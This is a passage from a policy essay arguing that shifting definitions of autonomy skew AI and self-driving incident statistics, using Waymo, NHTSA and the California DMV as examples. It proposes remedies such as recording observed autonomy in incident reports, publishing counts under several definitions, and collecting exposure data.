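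California's treatment of Waymo in November 2026 fits this objection. On 5 November, three of the company's cars drove into a stretch of freeway near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but on 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Sataua. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

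None of these events could have affected the 82% figure, which covers injuries on surface streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. One of those five, Miami, is not among the five areas in Waymo's safety comparison. The DMV was right not to wait for a rate, because a car that repeatedly enters closed roads has a fault that could kill a construction worker, even if it rarely crashes elsewhere.

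The premise should therefore be only that regulators act on the events they hear about. Definitions can still do harm. If a private owner's Level 2 car had driven into the same closure, the driver would have been responsible and the maker would have had no duty to report it. For a regulator looking for defects, an inclusion rule matters most when it excludes the only report of a defect.

The best supported of the three premises is that counts depend on where the line is drawn. When NHTSA changed its charts to classify crashes by the system engaged instead of the system installed, some crashes moved from the ADS column to the Level 2 column. A line may do little damage, however, if it doesn't move. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias largely cancels out when analysts compare one period with another. For example, if a database records 10% of all incidents and the true number rises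 from 1,000 to 1,500, the database's count rises from 100 to 150 and correctly shows growth of 50%.

That defence works only while the bias is stable. If the database recorded 20% of incidents in the second year, perhaps because its editors adopted a broader definition of an agent, its count would rise from 100 to 300, an increase of 200%. NHTSA changed its thresholds in 2025, the OECD replaced its classifier in 2024, and the Pentagon is now due to review its definition of autonomous weapons every year. The defence also doesn't apply to comparisons between categories in a single year, such as between ADS and Level 2 crashes.

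Tesla influenced its own classification through letters to California, which helped keep its city-streets software out of the state's testing statistics. The DMV made its own checks before it agreed that the software was at Level 2, so Tesla's influence did not necessarily distort the result. Companies can also make a product sound more autonomous, as sellers do when they rename a chatbot an "agent".

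Companies have less control over what journalists write. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the event nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This is partly because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, not everything that hurts other people.

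Public databases get almost nothing from companies, so a company can't easily keep an incident out of them by choosing a convenient label. But the company usually holds the only record of whether anyone was supervising, so it can influence the autonomy label even when the incident is public. Lin and colleagues observe that an operator often has both the most complete data and an interest in the result. They don't think this is a reason to reject operators' studies, which may be the only ones possible, but they want the methods to be open and others to repeat the work where they can.

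The argument is therefore strongest where companies label their own systems and the public compares the categories, as with content moderation or crashes involving Level 2 systems and ADS. It is much weaker for investigations of individual defects, where a broad duty to report helps more than a precise definition of autonomy.

### How much evidence to wait for

Whether this matters for policy depends partly on how much evidence governments should require before they act. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should guide AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is invaluable but warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to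 neglect some risks. It cites debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence to delay regulation.

Both groups want governments to make rules designed to generate evidence, so they agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The main difference is that Bommasani's group worries more about policy based on hype instead of science, while Casper's worries more that policy will never arrive because someone can always ask for another study.

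Autonomy statistics are a good example of the problem Casper's group describes. Suppose a legislature decides to regulate coding agents once autonomous ones cause 50 serious incidents a year. In the earlier invented set of 100 file deletions, 30 were autonomous incidents under CSET's levels, 70 under Wang's and none under the registry's top label. The threshold would be met only under Wang's definition, and an opponent of regulation could choose another without disputing any facts. If the companies also hold the logs, only they can meet a demand for better evidence.

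A good reply in favor of caution is that an early law has to define autonomy before anyone knows which systems cause problems, and reports filed under that law will carry its definition for years. California collected disengagement reports for more than a decade before the DMV concluded that they gave no meaningful safety insights. But a mistaken reporting rule is easier to correct than a mistaken ban, so the case for waiting is weakest for rules that only require companies to keep and share records. Stricter rules should be based on specific events, as California's freeway ban was, or on rates whose numerator and denominator use the same definition.

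### Recording what the system did

One remedy is to record observed autonomy in every incident report. Whoever files the report would state what the system did by itself, who was supposed to supervise it and whether they intervened. Operators of driverless fleets already collect much of this information, and developers of agents often have logs of each approval.

A regulator should ask for facts about how an agent was used rather than for its level of autonomy. A company can describe almost any agent as "supervised", but a log showing that a user approved a 300-line change after 0.8 seconds is harder to dispute. The reporting form would also need an "unknown" option, since a forced choice would turn missing information into false information. Collecting the data automatically would make reporting less work and leave less room for interpretation. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident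 Reporting* recommends exploring automatic collection, along with a standard classification system and a mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left gaps and produced data that could not be compared.

This remedy's main weakness is that it needs the company's cooperation or a legal duty to disclose, because news stories rarely contain these details. Drivers and users may also have reasons to misremember what they were doing, so their accounts need checking against the logs.

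### Publishing more than one count

An agency could also publish its totals under several definitions. NHTSA, for example, could show how many ADS crashes would remain if the Level 2 thresholds applied to both groups. This takes little work once the records exist, and it would show how much a conclusion depends on the definition. Waymo already does something similar with outcomes. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer with air-bag deployments and 95% fewer with serious injuries, so the conclusion that its cars crash less holds for all three.

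Companies and campaigners can already quote the total that suits them by choosing between databases. A single official table would still allow this, but it would put the rival figures next to each other. The agency could limit selective quoting by naming one headline definition before it sees the results and explaining what the figure is for. It should also apply every definition to the same individual records, because totals from separate sources would differ for reasons unrelated to the definitions, such as duplicates.

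### Collecting exposure

Exposure data, such as miles driven, would add the most to crash counts, because without it nobody can tell whether a system crashes more often because it is more dangerous or because it is driven more. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, or whether a human was driving for those miles. California's new rules do require mileage, so a national requirement would have a precedent. Companies may object that mileage reveals the size of their business, but regulators could address much of that concern by publishing the figures a few months late.

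For agents, a regulator would first have to choose a unit to count, and it may need several, such as sessions, actions and hours. Developers could classify a random sample of sessions rather than all of them. With a sample of 10,000, a company could estimate the share that ran with automatic approval to within about one percentage point. It is harder to establish whether anyone was watching, since an open window doesn't prove that someone was reading it. Model developers would also need help from the customers who build agents on their models.

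Small companies may find even this burdensome, so a duty could begin with the most widely used agents. It should not begin until incident forms record observed autonomy. Otherwise the regulator would know how many sessions ran without supervision but not how many incidents happened in those sessions, and researchers would have to guess, as they would with the ten crashes after a handover.
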